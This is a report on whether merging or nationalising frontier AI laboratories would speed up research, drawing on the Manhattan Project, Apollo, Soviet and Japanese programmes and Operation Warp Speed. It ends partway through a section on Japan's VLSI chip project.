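# Nationalised and state-consolidated AI research programmes: precedents, mechanisms and effect on research speed

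## What counts as a state-consolidated AI programme, and how is research speed measured?

A state-consolidated AI programme is a research effort in which a government brings separate teams, computing power, data or budgets under one authority, whether or not the government owns them. People who propose such a programme usually cite the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. In the United States, by contrast, a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and compete for chips, staff and customers. Organisations that train models at or near the best capability of the day are called frontier laboratories.

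Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the idea of a merged AI programme widely known in a 2024 essay predicting that the US government would end up running a single AI project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, developed this into a scenario they call the US National Project, in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. They contrast it with a "Light-Touch" world, much like that of 2025, where private companies do the research and the state intervenes little. They consider both scenarios unacceptably dangerous. Whether the national project would be faster is a separate question, and answering it requires defining "nationalisation" and "speed", since neither has one settled meaning.

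### Ownership, direction and pooling

Strictly, nationalisation is the transfer of ownership or controlling authority over a private organisation to the state. In arguments about AI, people use the same word for state ownership of a laboratory, state direction of its work, and the pooling of its inputs (chips, data, people) with those of other laboratories, though each can happen without the other two.

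The chipmaker Intel is an example of state ownership without consolidated research. In August 2025 President Trump announced that the US government would take roughly a tenth of the company in a deal worth up to $8.9 billion, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government got no seat on the board, and the deal did not move Intel's engineers into a laboratory shared with other organisations.

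A government can direct an AI company without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that in 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed that users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. The government held no shares in Anthropic but still had authority over the model's release. Governments can also use contracts to direct the research itself, as defence ministries have long done with private weapons makers.

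Pooling alone is common in science. Since 1971, laboratories around the world have deposited their protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive they all use. Each laboratory still belongs to its own university or company and chooses its own research questions.

The distinction matters for research speed because a change of ownership does not by itself move chips or researchers. Consolidation can speed up research only by pooling resources or directing them better, and direction can also do harm. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where the state can already steer private laboratories through procurement, data rules and the allocation of computing power. A Chinese laboratory taken over by the state could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power.

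### From grants to a single project

Governments can involve themselves in AI research to very different degrees. The lightest involvement is a ministry funding projects that researchers propose. A government may go further and run a computing facility that many groups use, hold a contest for public support, as South Korea has done for a national AI model, or buy shares in a laboratory. State involvement is greatest when one authority sets the goal, holds the budget and assigns the staff.

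| Form | Who owns the laboratories | Who chooses the research | What the laboratories share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Existing owners | Researchers propose, the state selects | Usually only published results |
| Shared computing facility | Existing owners | The users, within the rules of access | Compute |
| State-run competition | Existing owners | The state sets the goal, each team its method | Sometimes compute and data |
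| Equity stake | The state, in part | Management, unless the stake carries votes or a veto | Nothing, by itself |
| Single directed project | The state, its contractors or both | One authority | Compute, data, staff and know-how |

Equity stakes are hard to place in this order because the influence they give the state varies. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) recommends placing any public holding in an AI company in a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights. Such a stake would give the state less influence over research than an ordinary contest does. By contrast, the "golden share" that the US government obtained in U.S. Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions.

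Steps towards state control can also be ranked by how much authority they give the government. The Cairo Review expects the United States to begin with visibility, meaning mandatory reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. Conditional permission would follow, with the government controlling certain releases and having a say over high-risk capabilities. The third stage would be operational integration: classified development, government-directed use of capacity, and priority access to hardware and power. The Review expects outright seizure to become a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. The steps short of seizure are usually called soft nationalisation, meaning state influence over private laboratories through contracts, equity stakes, security rules and oversight, without full ownership.

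Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on public procurement and export controls as nationalisation, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That is probably true under such a broad definition. But subsidies and export controls leave rival laboratories separate, so the definition is of little use for judging the effect of merging them.

### What there is to merge

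AI research runs on several inputs, and a government that wanted to combine them would face a different job with each.

Training compute is the total calculation used to train one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In a large training run, many thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. If a law put two companies' data centres in different states under one agency, engineers would still have to link the sites or adopt training methods that need less communication before both could train the same model. The companies may also use different chips. Google trains on processors of its own design, while many rivals use Nvidia's, and software tuned for one kind has to be reworked for the other.

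Experiment compute is what a laboratory uses to try out ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. It is physically easier to pool than compute for final training runs, because researchers can run many small experiments independently at scattered sites. Deciding whose experiments to run is harder. A merged programme could also avoid duplicating experiments that two separate laboratories would both have run. It could move chips from paying customers to researchers too, but any single company can already do that, so the extra research would not be a benefit of merging.

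Data costs almost nothing to copy, but licences and privacy terms often allow only one company to use it. Laboratories that have all collected text from the public web also gain little by combining their collections, because much of the material overlaps.

Researchers cannot be copied, and they can resign. Anthropic began in 2021 as a breakaway group from OpenAI whose members doubted that their employer would develop AI safely, according to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The two companies are now close competitors, and a government that merged them would be reuniting people who had chosen to separate.

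A merger can also pool know-how, the practical knowledge of which methods work and which have failed. Some of it is in code and documents that a company could hand over in a day. The rest is in teams' habits and spreads slowly as people work together. Rivals already learn some of this know-how through published papers and hiring, so a merger adds only what they have not yet learned. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit one team gets from another's research without paying for it. Compartmentalisation, a security rule that limits each worker to the information their own task requires, can prevent even the remaining gain by keeping teams with the same employer from learning from each other.

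### Measuring research speed

Research speed here means how fast researchers reach a stated goal or improve the best capability. Spending and the number of papers published are poor substitutes, because a new state programme would probably raise spending and, if it were secret, cut publication, whether or not research sped up.

The simplest measure of research speed is the time a project takes to reach a stated goal. This suits projects with a clear endpoint, such as a working bomb or a Moon landing, provided that someone set the goal in advance and outsiders can check whether it was met. The starting date also matters, because a project can look years faster if it is timed from its official founding and earlier research is left out. AI has no agreed endpoint, and two people can accept the same test results but disagree about whether "human-level AI" has been achieved.

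Measuring research speed by how quickly the best models improve does not require defining a finish line. Testers run successive models on the same tasks and plot the best score against the date. However, once models can answer a test's hardest questions, the test no longer registers further progress, and a ten-point gain near the top of a scale may take far more work than one near the bottom. Outsiders can also test only the models they have access to. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. If so, public results lag behind the most advanced models by an unknown amount, and a classified state project would make that gap even harder to estimate.

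Lag behind the leader is how long a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader has reached it. Governments care most about this measure, but it is hard to estimate, and Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead among their open research questions. A lag can also shrink because the leader slows down. Axios reported that Anthropic recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, and a rival working at its usual pace would have gained on it during that time.

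The measures can give conflicting results for the same programme. A country well behind the frontier might cut its lag quickly by building on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run and adapt. That would be a success for the country, but it would not improve on the world's best model.

### One-off gains, growth-rate gains and the missing comparison

If merging laboratories helps, it might produce a one-off gain, which is a single jump ahead from combining what already exists, after which progress continues at its former rate. It might instead produce a growth-rate gain, which is a lasting rise in that rate. Doubling a laboratory's chips by merger looks like a one-off gain, since the merger can happen only once. A better way of choosing experiments would be a growth-rate gain if it lasted.

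Suppose, for illustration, that the best models gain *r* = 10 points a year on some index. A merger that adds a one-off jump of *J* = 10 points puts research permanently *J*/*r*, or one year, ahead of where it would have been. A merger that instead raises the rate by *d* = 2 points a year adds almost nothing at first but overtakes the jump after *J*/*d*, or five years. The jump is therefore more useful when the goal is near. A goal 20 points away takes two years at the original pace, one year with the jump and about 20 months at the faster rate. A goal 100 points away takes ten years at the original pace, nine with the jump and about eight years and four months at the faster rate.

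The two effects can also have opposite signs. If the same merger brought the 10-point jump but slowed later progress from 10 points a year to 8, perhaps because rivalry had gone, the programme would be ahead for five years and behind after that. An observer who checked after two months might see only the disruption of moving staff and rewriting software, while one who checked after two years would report a success.

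To measure the effect of consolidation, one has to compare the programme with what the same researchers would have achieved without it over the same years. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, even with a long and accurate record of the programme. The problem is worse for AI because governments do not consolidate research at random moments. The Cairo Review names the events most likely to push Washington towards tighter control: a model that crosses a dangerous threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on AI, or a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Any of these would probably bring more money and urgency whether or not anyone merged the laboratories, so if research then sped up, the merger would be only one possible cause.

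The available substitutes all have weaknesses. Before-and-after comparisons include the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. A comparison with another country also reflects differences in talent, wealth and access to chips. Case histories tend to cover famous projects, and projects tend to become famous by succeeding. These methods can still narrow the range of plausible answers, especially where several with different faults give similar answers.

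### Where things stood in late 2026

At the start of December 2026 the American frontier laboratories were still not state-owned. Anthropic had become a publicly traded company in November, when it listed on the Nasdaq at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, NPR reported. The federal government had meanwhile become an active shareholder in other companies. CBS News put its portfolio at 41 companies, a count that came from the Cato Institute, but Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists only 15 deals as closed, with four closed in part and 22 announced. The holdings that CBS described were in steel, chips and minerals, and none was in a frontier laboratory.

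Calls for public ownership or control came from several political directions. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June that the largest AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026), and in October the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for outright nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). On the right, Trump had shown interest in public stakes, and a draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. Within the industry, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested on 30 November that the government have the power to block training runs or releases. Opponents included the free-market R Street Institute, which published *The United States Must Reject Government Control of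 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Nearly all of these proposals concern ownership or direction, and pooling comes up less often. Kim comes closer to pooling in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, arguing for public oversight of computing, electricity and data, modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal body that took charge of power generation in a poor region of the American South in the 1930s.

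Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm election, the main political change since October. They take control in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI. The leading proposals, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. None of these proposals would merge laboratories.

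## What made the Manhattan Project and Apollo fast, and was it consolidation?

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both were crash programmes, state projects that accept high cost and waste to reach one goal quickly. Each had a single authority in charge. They also had huge budgets, a goal everyone involved understood, and first claim on American industry, any of which might explain their speed better than consolidation does.

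### From committees to Army control

US government support for a bomb began small. In October 1939 President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in response to a letter from Albert Einstein warning that uranium bombs were conceivable and that Germany was probably working on them. The committee's first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling 2010). Universities did most of the early research, largely with money from private foundations. In June 1940 the committee came under a new National Defense Research Committee, and a year later under the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), whose director, Vannevar Bush, reported directly to the president. Physicists such as Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley complained throughout that the work was moving too slowly.

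A British report sped up the American programme. In July 1941 Bush received a draft from the MAUD Committee, a British group studying whether a nuclear weapon was possible. It concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that one could be ready in roughly two years. American reviewers confirmed the main conclusions in November, and the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war a month later. According to Gosling, the programme had been short of money and had no deadlines, but by the spring of 1942 it had a clear goal, plenty of money and too little time.

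The Army took over only after that. Bush needed engineers to build factories, so in mid-1942 he arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to handle procurement, engineering design and the choice of sites. The Corps established the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August. Its first head, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. Nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the Army and the OSRD. On 17 September the Army gave command to Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, and within two days he had moved to acquire the site. Bush reported in *Present Status and Future Program* that a conference on 23 September had led to a new Military Policy Committee, with representatives from the Army, the Navy and the OSRD. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December.

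This sequence is a rough before-and-after test of consolidation. The uranium work had a coordinating committee from 1939 but still went slowly. It sped up in early 1942, before the Army was in command, and then ran into trouble under the Army's first commander. Unified authority helped, because Groves and the Military Policy Committee removed an obstacle, but it had not been enough on its own.

The first bomb test took place in July 1945, about two and a half years after Roosevelt's December 1942 decision and five years and nine months after the first committee met. This was close to the more hopeful forecasts. In May 1941, a scientific committee had judged that a bomb could not come before 1945. In late 1942, the chemical company DuPont said that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely, and that December Bush told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half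 of 1945.

The cost forecasts were much less accurate. By the end of 1944 the Manhattan Project had spent $1.3 billion, nearly nine times the original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the total cost from 1942 to 1946 at $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. It gives the peak as 0.4% of national income and 1% of federal spending, but dates it to 1946, which is probably a mistake. Monthly accounts from an official history, which a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), show that spending was highest in 1944, at $939 million, also about 0.4% of that year's national income.

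Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, took his headcount from a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but many workers stayed only briefly, and he estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, accounted for a couple of thousand of them at most. Nearly everyone else was building or running factories, so much of the speed that people now admire was speed of construction. Goldberg (1995) pointed out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' contribution was crucial, but only one of many on which the project depended.

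### Several routes to the same material

Both kinds of bomb needed fissile material, whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. One option was uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the common uranium-238, so engineers could separate the two only by using a weight difference of just over 1%. The other was plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, then called a pile.

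By May 1942 the programme's scientific leaders were weighing four methods:

- Gaseous diffusion forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly more readily.
- The centrifuge spun the gas so that the heavier atoms moved outward.
- Electromagnetic separation sent charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- The pile made plutonium, which chemists then had to extract from highly radioactive uranium.

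The leaders could not tell which of the four methods would work, so they recommended pursuing all of them as fast as possible. Funding several technical routes to one goal at once, because nobody knows which will work, is called the strategy of parallel paths. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose prototypes kept failing from vibration. They moved the other three straight towards full-scale plants, although a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, later tested the plutonium process.

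Pursuing several routes in parallel raises the chance that at least one works in time. If each of *n* independent routes has a probability *p* of working in time, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 40%, using three routes instead of one raises the chance from 40% to 78%. The formula overstates the benefit when the same problem can stop every route, as a shortage of uranium ore would have done. It also leaves out how the routes can help one another, which mattered a great deal in practice.

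Skipping the pilot stage led to failures and delays. The magnet coils in the first electromagnetic units short-circuited, and Groves shut those units down in December 1943. The first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant still had no satisfactory barrier. Groves responded by having the diffusion plant enrich uranium part of the way and the electromagnetic plant continue from there, instead of having each plant do the whole job alone.

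This is good evidence for unified control, because Groves could order a factory redesigned around another plant's half-finished product. Separate owners, each with a contract to deliver bomb-grade uranium, would have had much less reason to redesign their factories around a competitor's.

But the next part of the solution came from outside the merged project. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb programme, but the physicist Philip Abelson continued his Navy research on thermal diffusion, which separates uranium in tall columns with a hot wall and a cold one. Bush and his deputy, James Conant, had judged the method too slow in 1942. In April 1944, with the main plants in difficulty, the head of Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, suggested to Groves that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could feed them. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, against Abelson's 100, and gave the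 contractor 90 days to get it working. If the Army had absorbed Abelson's group in 1942, the project's leaders might well have ended work on a method they had already decided not to back.

Los Alamos also worked on two bomb designs at once. Most of its weapons engineers concentrated on a gun that fired one piece of fissile material into another, while Seth Neddermeyer worked with little support on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. In the summer of 1944, tests on plutonium from the Oak Ridge pile showed that its chain reaction would start too early in a gun. Implosion was then the only way to use the plutonium, and the bomb tested in July 1945 was an implosion device.

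### Priority, contractors and secrecy

The government could also give the project things that no private buyer could get in wartime. The War Production Board decided which projects got scarce materials first, and in September 1942 its head refused Groves the top rating. He gave way after Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to end because the board would not support it, according to the historical article *Groves takes command*. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Conant called the AAA rating for materials and manpower one of the project's turning points. When the electromagnetic plant needed more copper than the country could spare, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. By the end of the war, the Tennessee site was using a seventh of the electricity generated in the United States.

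The Manhattan Project did not require the Army to merge its suppliers. The government owned the plants and private contractors ran them. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant and the Tennessee Eastman Corporation operated it, while DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus one dollar. The University of California supplied staff for Los Alamos. These organisations kept their own employees and managers, and they argued. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago complained that they were becoming a subsidiary of DuPont. In early 1943 DuPont compared its own helium-cooled reactor design with the laboratory's water-cooled one and adopted the laboratory's. Gosling writes that keen competition between the isotope-separation groups added to the urgency in late 1942, when each group knew that a decision was coming.

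The Army did consolidate research in a stronger sense at Los Alamos. In 1942 scientists were studying fission and bomb theory at several universities, and Oppenheimer argued that a single laboratory would make the work faster and better coordinated. From the spring of 1943 he gathered staff and equipment from across the country at one isolated site. He also insisted that scientists be able to talk to one another within the site.

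Groves enforced strict compartmentalisation. The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in April 1943 after only weeks at Los Alamos. *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory's administration, recounts that he told Oppenheimer the policy meant attempting a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". The laboratory's weekly colloquium was a partial exception. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves objected that it covered too much of the project, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientific staff but exclude technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and Chicago, even though Los Alamos needed that information.

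Secrecy also helped the Manhattan Project move quickly. Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, and in February 1944 congressional leaders in effect gave him unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about. Secrecy did not keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union, because two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, each passed it information without knowing about the other.

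### Apollo

President Kennedy proposed in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, to land on the Moon by the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, a little over eight years later. The Congressional Research Service found that the programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars, and that, like the Manhattan Project, it took about 0.4% of national income in its peak year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* gives 0.8% for the same period because it counts NASA's whole budget. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its height, most of them for contractors.

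NASA was partly the product of a merger. It absorbed an older civilian aeronautics agency in 1958 and the Army's main rocket team, under Wernher von Braun, in 1960. But it kept its contractors as separate companies. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman built the lander. NASA's managers set the requirements and made sure the pieces fitted together. They also took risks to save time, flying all three stages of the Saturn V together on its first launch when the usual practice was to test them one at a time. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts, and no crew flew an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968.

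The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with American energy research after the 1973 oil shock, which Congress also consolidated. Congress brought federal energy programmes into a single research agency in 1974, then combined that agency with about 50 other offices and programmes in the Department of Energy in 1977. Research spending over 35 years came to $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo cost, yet people generally regard the results as less successful. The Service stresses that energy research had several, sometimes conflicting goals, including cheap fuel, a variety of sources and a cleaner environment. It also stresses that the products of energy research had to sell on the open market, whereas the government was the only customer for bombs and Moon rockets. Annual spending was also a smaller share of the economy, so the case does not isolate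 the effect of the merger, but it does show that consolidation and a large total budget are not enough for success.

### Rivals with different organisation

Other countries pursued the same two goals with different structures. Four of their efforts are the nearest thing available to a comparison group.

| Effort | Control | Money and industry | Knowledge at the start | Goal and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
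| German wartime fission research | Several competing institutes | A tiny fraction of American spending; industry under wartime strain | German chemists had discovered fission | No commitment to build a bomb; none built |
| Japanese wartime bomb research | Separate army and navy projects | Severe shortages, including uranium | Published physics | A bomb, at low priority; none built |
| Soviet bomb project | One state committee | About 600,000 people; a war-damaged economy | Proof that a bomb worked, plus stolen designs | A bomb; first test in August 1949 |
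| Soviet Moon landing effort | State-owned but divided between rival design bureaus | Less money than Apollo | Long experience with rockets | A landing, from 1964; never achieved |

The German bomb programme is weak evidence for merging research groups. Its groups competed for uranium and heavy water, and the government had little success in forming a coherent strategy. Gosling writes that by the end of the war the Germans were little nearer to a bomb than at the beginning. But German officials had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and they never paid for the industrial plants needed to build one. Merging the institutes would have settled who got the heavy water, but it would not have produced plants like those at Oak Ridge.

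American officials did not know that Germany was hardly competing to build a bomb. According to Houghton's study of scientific intelligence, they believed the German project was well ahead until American intelligence discovered in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time. So rivalry probably did spur the Manhattan Project during its most important years.

Japan divided its work between an army project in Tokyo and a navy project in Kyoto. Combining them would have avoided some duplication, but neither had the uranium or the industrial capacity to make a weapon. British scientists led the world on the theory of the bomb in 1941, but they lacked the resources to build one while their country was fighting for survival. Many of them joined the American project, and this pooling across borders worked because the Americans had the factories.

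The Soviet bomb project was about as consolidated as the Manhattan Project, but it took longer. After Hiroshima, Stalin put it under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. The committee had a clear goal, enormous power over labour and industry, and detailed intelligence on the American design. Soviet leaders also knew that a bomb was possible, which nobody had known in 1942. The number of people involved was probably similar, since Wellerstein cites estimates of about 600,000. Yet the first Soviet test came four years after the committee's creation, while the Americans had needed about two and a half years from Roosevelt's approval of full-scale construction. The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build the plants in a country wrecked by war, so industrial capacity probably explains much of the gap.

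The Soviet Moon effort is the best evidence that divided authority can slow a programme. The state owned everything, but the chief designers ran their bureaus almost as rival firms. In 1964 the leadership gave the landing to Sergei Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to Vladimir Chelomei. Korolev had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, over which propellants to use, so he turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines. The resulting N1 rocket had 30 engines in its first stage, and all four of its flights between 1969 and 1972 failed.

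Division among the design bureaus was one of several Soviet handicaps. The Soviet Union committed to a landing three years after the United States and spent less, and Korolev died in 1966. To save money and time, its engineers never built a stand to test the N1's complete first stage. The same system of design bureaus had also launched the first satellite and the first astronaut. Still, the rivalry between bureaus and much of the duplication persisted under full state ownership.

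### A crash programme without a merger

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, deliberately kept the competitors separate. The government announced it on 15 May 2020, aiming to have 300 million doses and deliver the first of them by January 2021. It backed six leading candidates based on three technologies, so that one scientific failure would not make the whole programme fail.

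| Company | Technology | Main US contracts in 2020 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | About $2.5 billion for development and 100 million doses | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | About $1.5 billion for development and 100 million doses | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | None |
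| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | None |

The companies kept their own staff, patents and methods. The government removed much of their financial risk by paying for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so factories could produce doses during the trials. It gave suppliers priority ratings for scarce materials, much as the War Production Board had done for Groves, and helped coordinate the trials. The first vaccine received emergency authorisation on 11 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years. Manufacturing took longer, and the companies fell far short of 300 million doses by January.

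It is uncertain how much of that speed the programme caused. Scientists had spent years working on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, and Moderna injected its first trial volunteer two months before the government announced the operation. Pfizer took no US government money for development and still finished first, although it had a guaranteed buyer. But Warp Speed does show that a government can pay for several approaches at once, accept waste and resolve supply problems without placing the researchers under one employer. Vaccine development was also easier to organise this way than the bomb, since each company could make a complete vaccine by itself.

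Wider American research in the Second World War also relied on contracts. Apart from the bomb, the OSRD supported research on radar, medicines and much else, signing more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on all the inventions the agency funded to compare patenting before and after the war in places and technologies with more or less of this work. The contracts set off growth in local technology clusters that lasted until at least the 1970s, along with gains in high-tech businesses and jobs. Growth was strongest where inventors already patented heavily before 1940, although those places had not been pulling ahead of others before the war.

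This is some of the best statistical evidence on a large wartime research programme, but it is easy to misuse in arguments about speed. Gross and Sampat measured patenting by region over decades. They did not estimate how much sooner radar or penicillin arrived because of the OSRD, or compare a merged programme with a dispersed one. If anything, the growth they found came from research that the government had left spread across many organisations.

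### What carries over to AI

Money was the state's largest contribution to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but it would matter less in AI. Epoch AI calculates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would equal about $122 billion a year today. Private companies already spend more than that on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that capital spending by five of the largest companies is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026. A government could still add to this spending.

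Pursuing several methods in parallel carries over well to AI, where competing laboratories already do this without anyone planning it. A single authority could choose the mix of methods more deliberately and move resources as results came in, as Groves did in 1944. It could also close a promising line of research too early, and there might be no equivalent of Abelson's Navy laboratory to keep it alive. The methods may also be harder to combine in AI, because one plant could use partly enriched uranium from another, but one company cannot normally finish training another's half-trained model.

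Priority is the hardest feature for private laboratories to supply for themselves. If electricity, chips or building permits limit progress, a government could speed up research by putting laboratories first in line for them, without merging the companies. This would help much less if the limit were a shortage of good ideas. Groves knew in 1943 roughly what his factories had to produce, while AI researchers are often unsure which experiment will lead to a better model.

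The clear endpoint, which let Groves cut every line of research that did not contribute to it, is the hardest feature to copy. A state AI project might aim for the best possible model, safe military systems, national prestige and commercial growth all at once, with private customers for much of what it produced. In those respects it would resemble American energy research after 1973 more than it would resemble Apollo. A government could narrow the goal to something outsiders can test, such as a given score on a set of hard tasks by a fixed date, but researchers would then have a strong incentive to optimise for the test.

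## What happened when governments merged national computing research?

Since the late 1960s, several governments have merged parts of their national computing research, usually because they feared IBM or a rival country. In some ways these programmes are better precedents for a merged AI effort than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, because the technology was changing quickly and the participants had commercial competitors. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative were themselves AI programmes. Several were research consortia, in which rival firms carry out or fund some research together, often with public money.

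| Programme | Years | Aim | Structure | Budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Unified System | Decided 1967–69, machines from about 1972 | One compatible family of computers | A single design, shared with allied countries | No reliable total | Thousands of machines, years behind IBM |
| Japan's VLSI project | 1976–80 | Chips to match IBM's next computers | Five firms, one joint laboratory | 70 billion yen ($288 million) | Main technical aims met; Japan came to lead in memory chips |
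| Japan's Fifth Generation | 1982–92 | Parallel computers that reason | One central institute | 54 billion yen ($417 million) | Working prototypes, no commercial success |
| Britain's Alvey Programme | 1983–88 | Stronger chips, software and AI | About 200 joint projects | £350 million | Many technical aims met; industry kept losing ground |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–93 | Machine intelligence for the military | Contracts under one agency | About $1 billion | Useful parts, but not the planned machines |
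| SEMATECH (US) | From 1987, federal money until 1996 | Better chip manufacturing | 14 firms, one shared facility | About $200 million a year | Technical progress on schedule; industry recovered for several reasons |

### Japan's VLSI project

In 1975 Japanese politicians heard rumours that IBM would soon launch a computer, the Future System, built on very large scale integration (VLSI) chips, which hold tens of thousands of transistors or more. Leaders of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted Japan's much smaller computer makers to develop such chips together. As Sakakibara (1983) recounts in *From Imitation to Innovation*, the companies objected, and even the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's industrial policy, doubted that they would cooperate. MITI had pushed six computer makers into three pairs in 1971, but the partners had kept competing. Fujitsu,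 Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba nevertheless accepted a shared laboratory because the subsidy depended on it.

The government lent the project about 30 billion yen of its 70 billion yen budget, interest-free. Around 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the companies, worked in a wing of NEC's research centre. The companies had taken half a year to agree on the site. The researchers studied problems that all chipmakers shared, such as drawing finer lines on silicon and growing purer crystals. Two other laboratories, spread across the companies, did more applied work, and each company kept its own chip business. Most of the research took place in the companies' separate laboratories, according to the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*.

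By March 1980 the researchers had built three kinds of machine that used electron beams to draw lines a micrometre wide or less. Yasuo Tarui, the head of the joint laboratory, said Japan had caught up with IBM in chip technology. The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Inventors from different companies shared 16% of the applications. Tarui thought this showed real interaction between rivals, though most inventions came from within a single company.

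The project's main technical forecast was wrong. Its planners expected chip factories to need electron beams in the 1980s, but optical machines kept improving and were used instead, as Sigurdson (2004) explains in *VLSI Revisited*. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that built those optical machines, had supplied equipment to the project but had no part in its research discussions. The mistake did little harm, because purer silicon and better testing were useful with either type of machine.

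IBM had abandoned the Future System in 1975, before the project began. Other American companies were investing heavily. Bell Laboratories, for example, had reportedly put 1,500 people and $117 million into VLSI. Even so, Japanese companies at one point in the 1980s supplied about 90% of the world's 256K memory chips, and in 1989 Japan had 53% of the overall chip market, compared with America's 37%.

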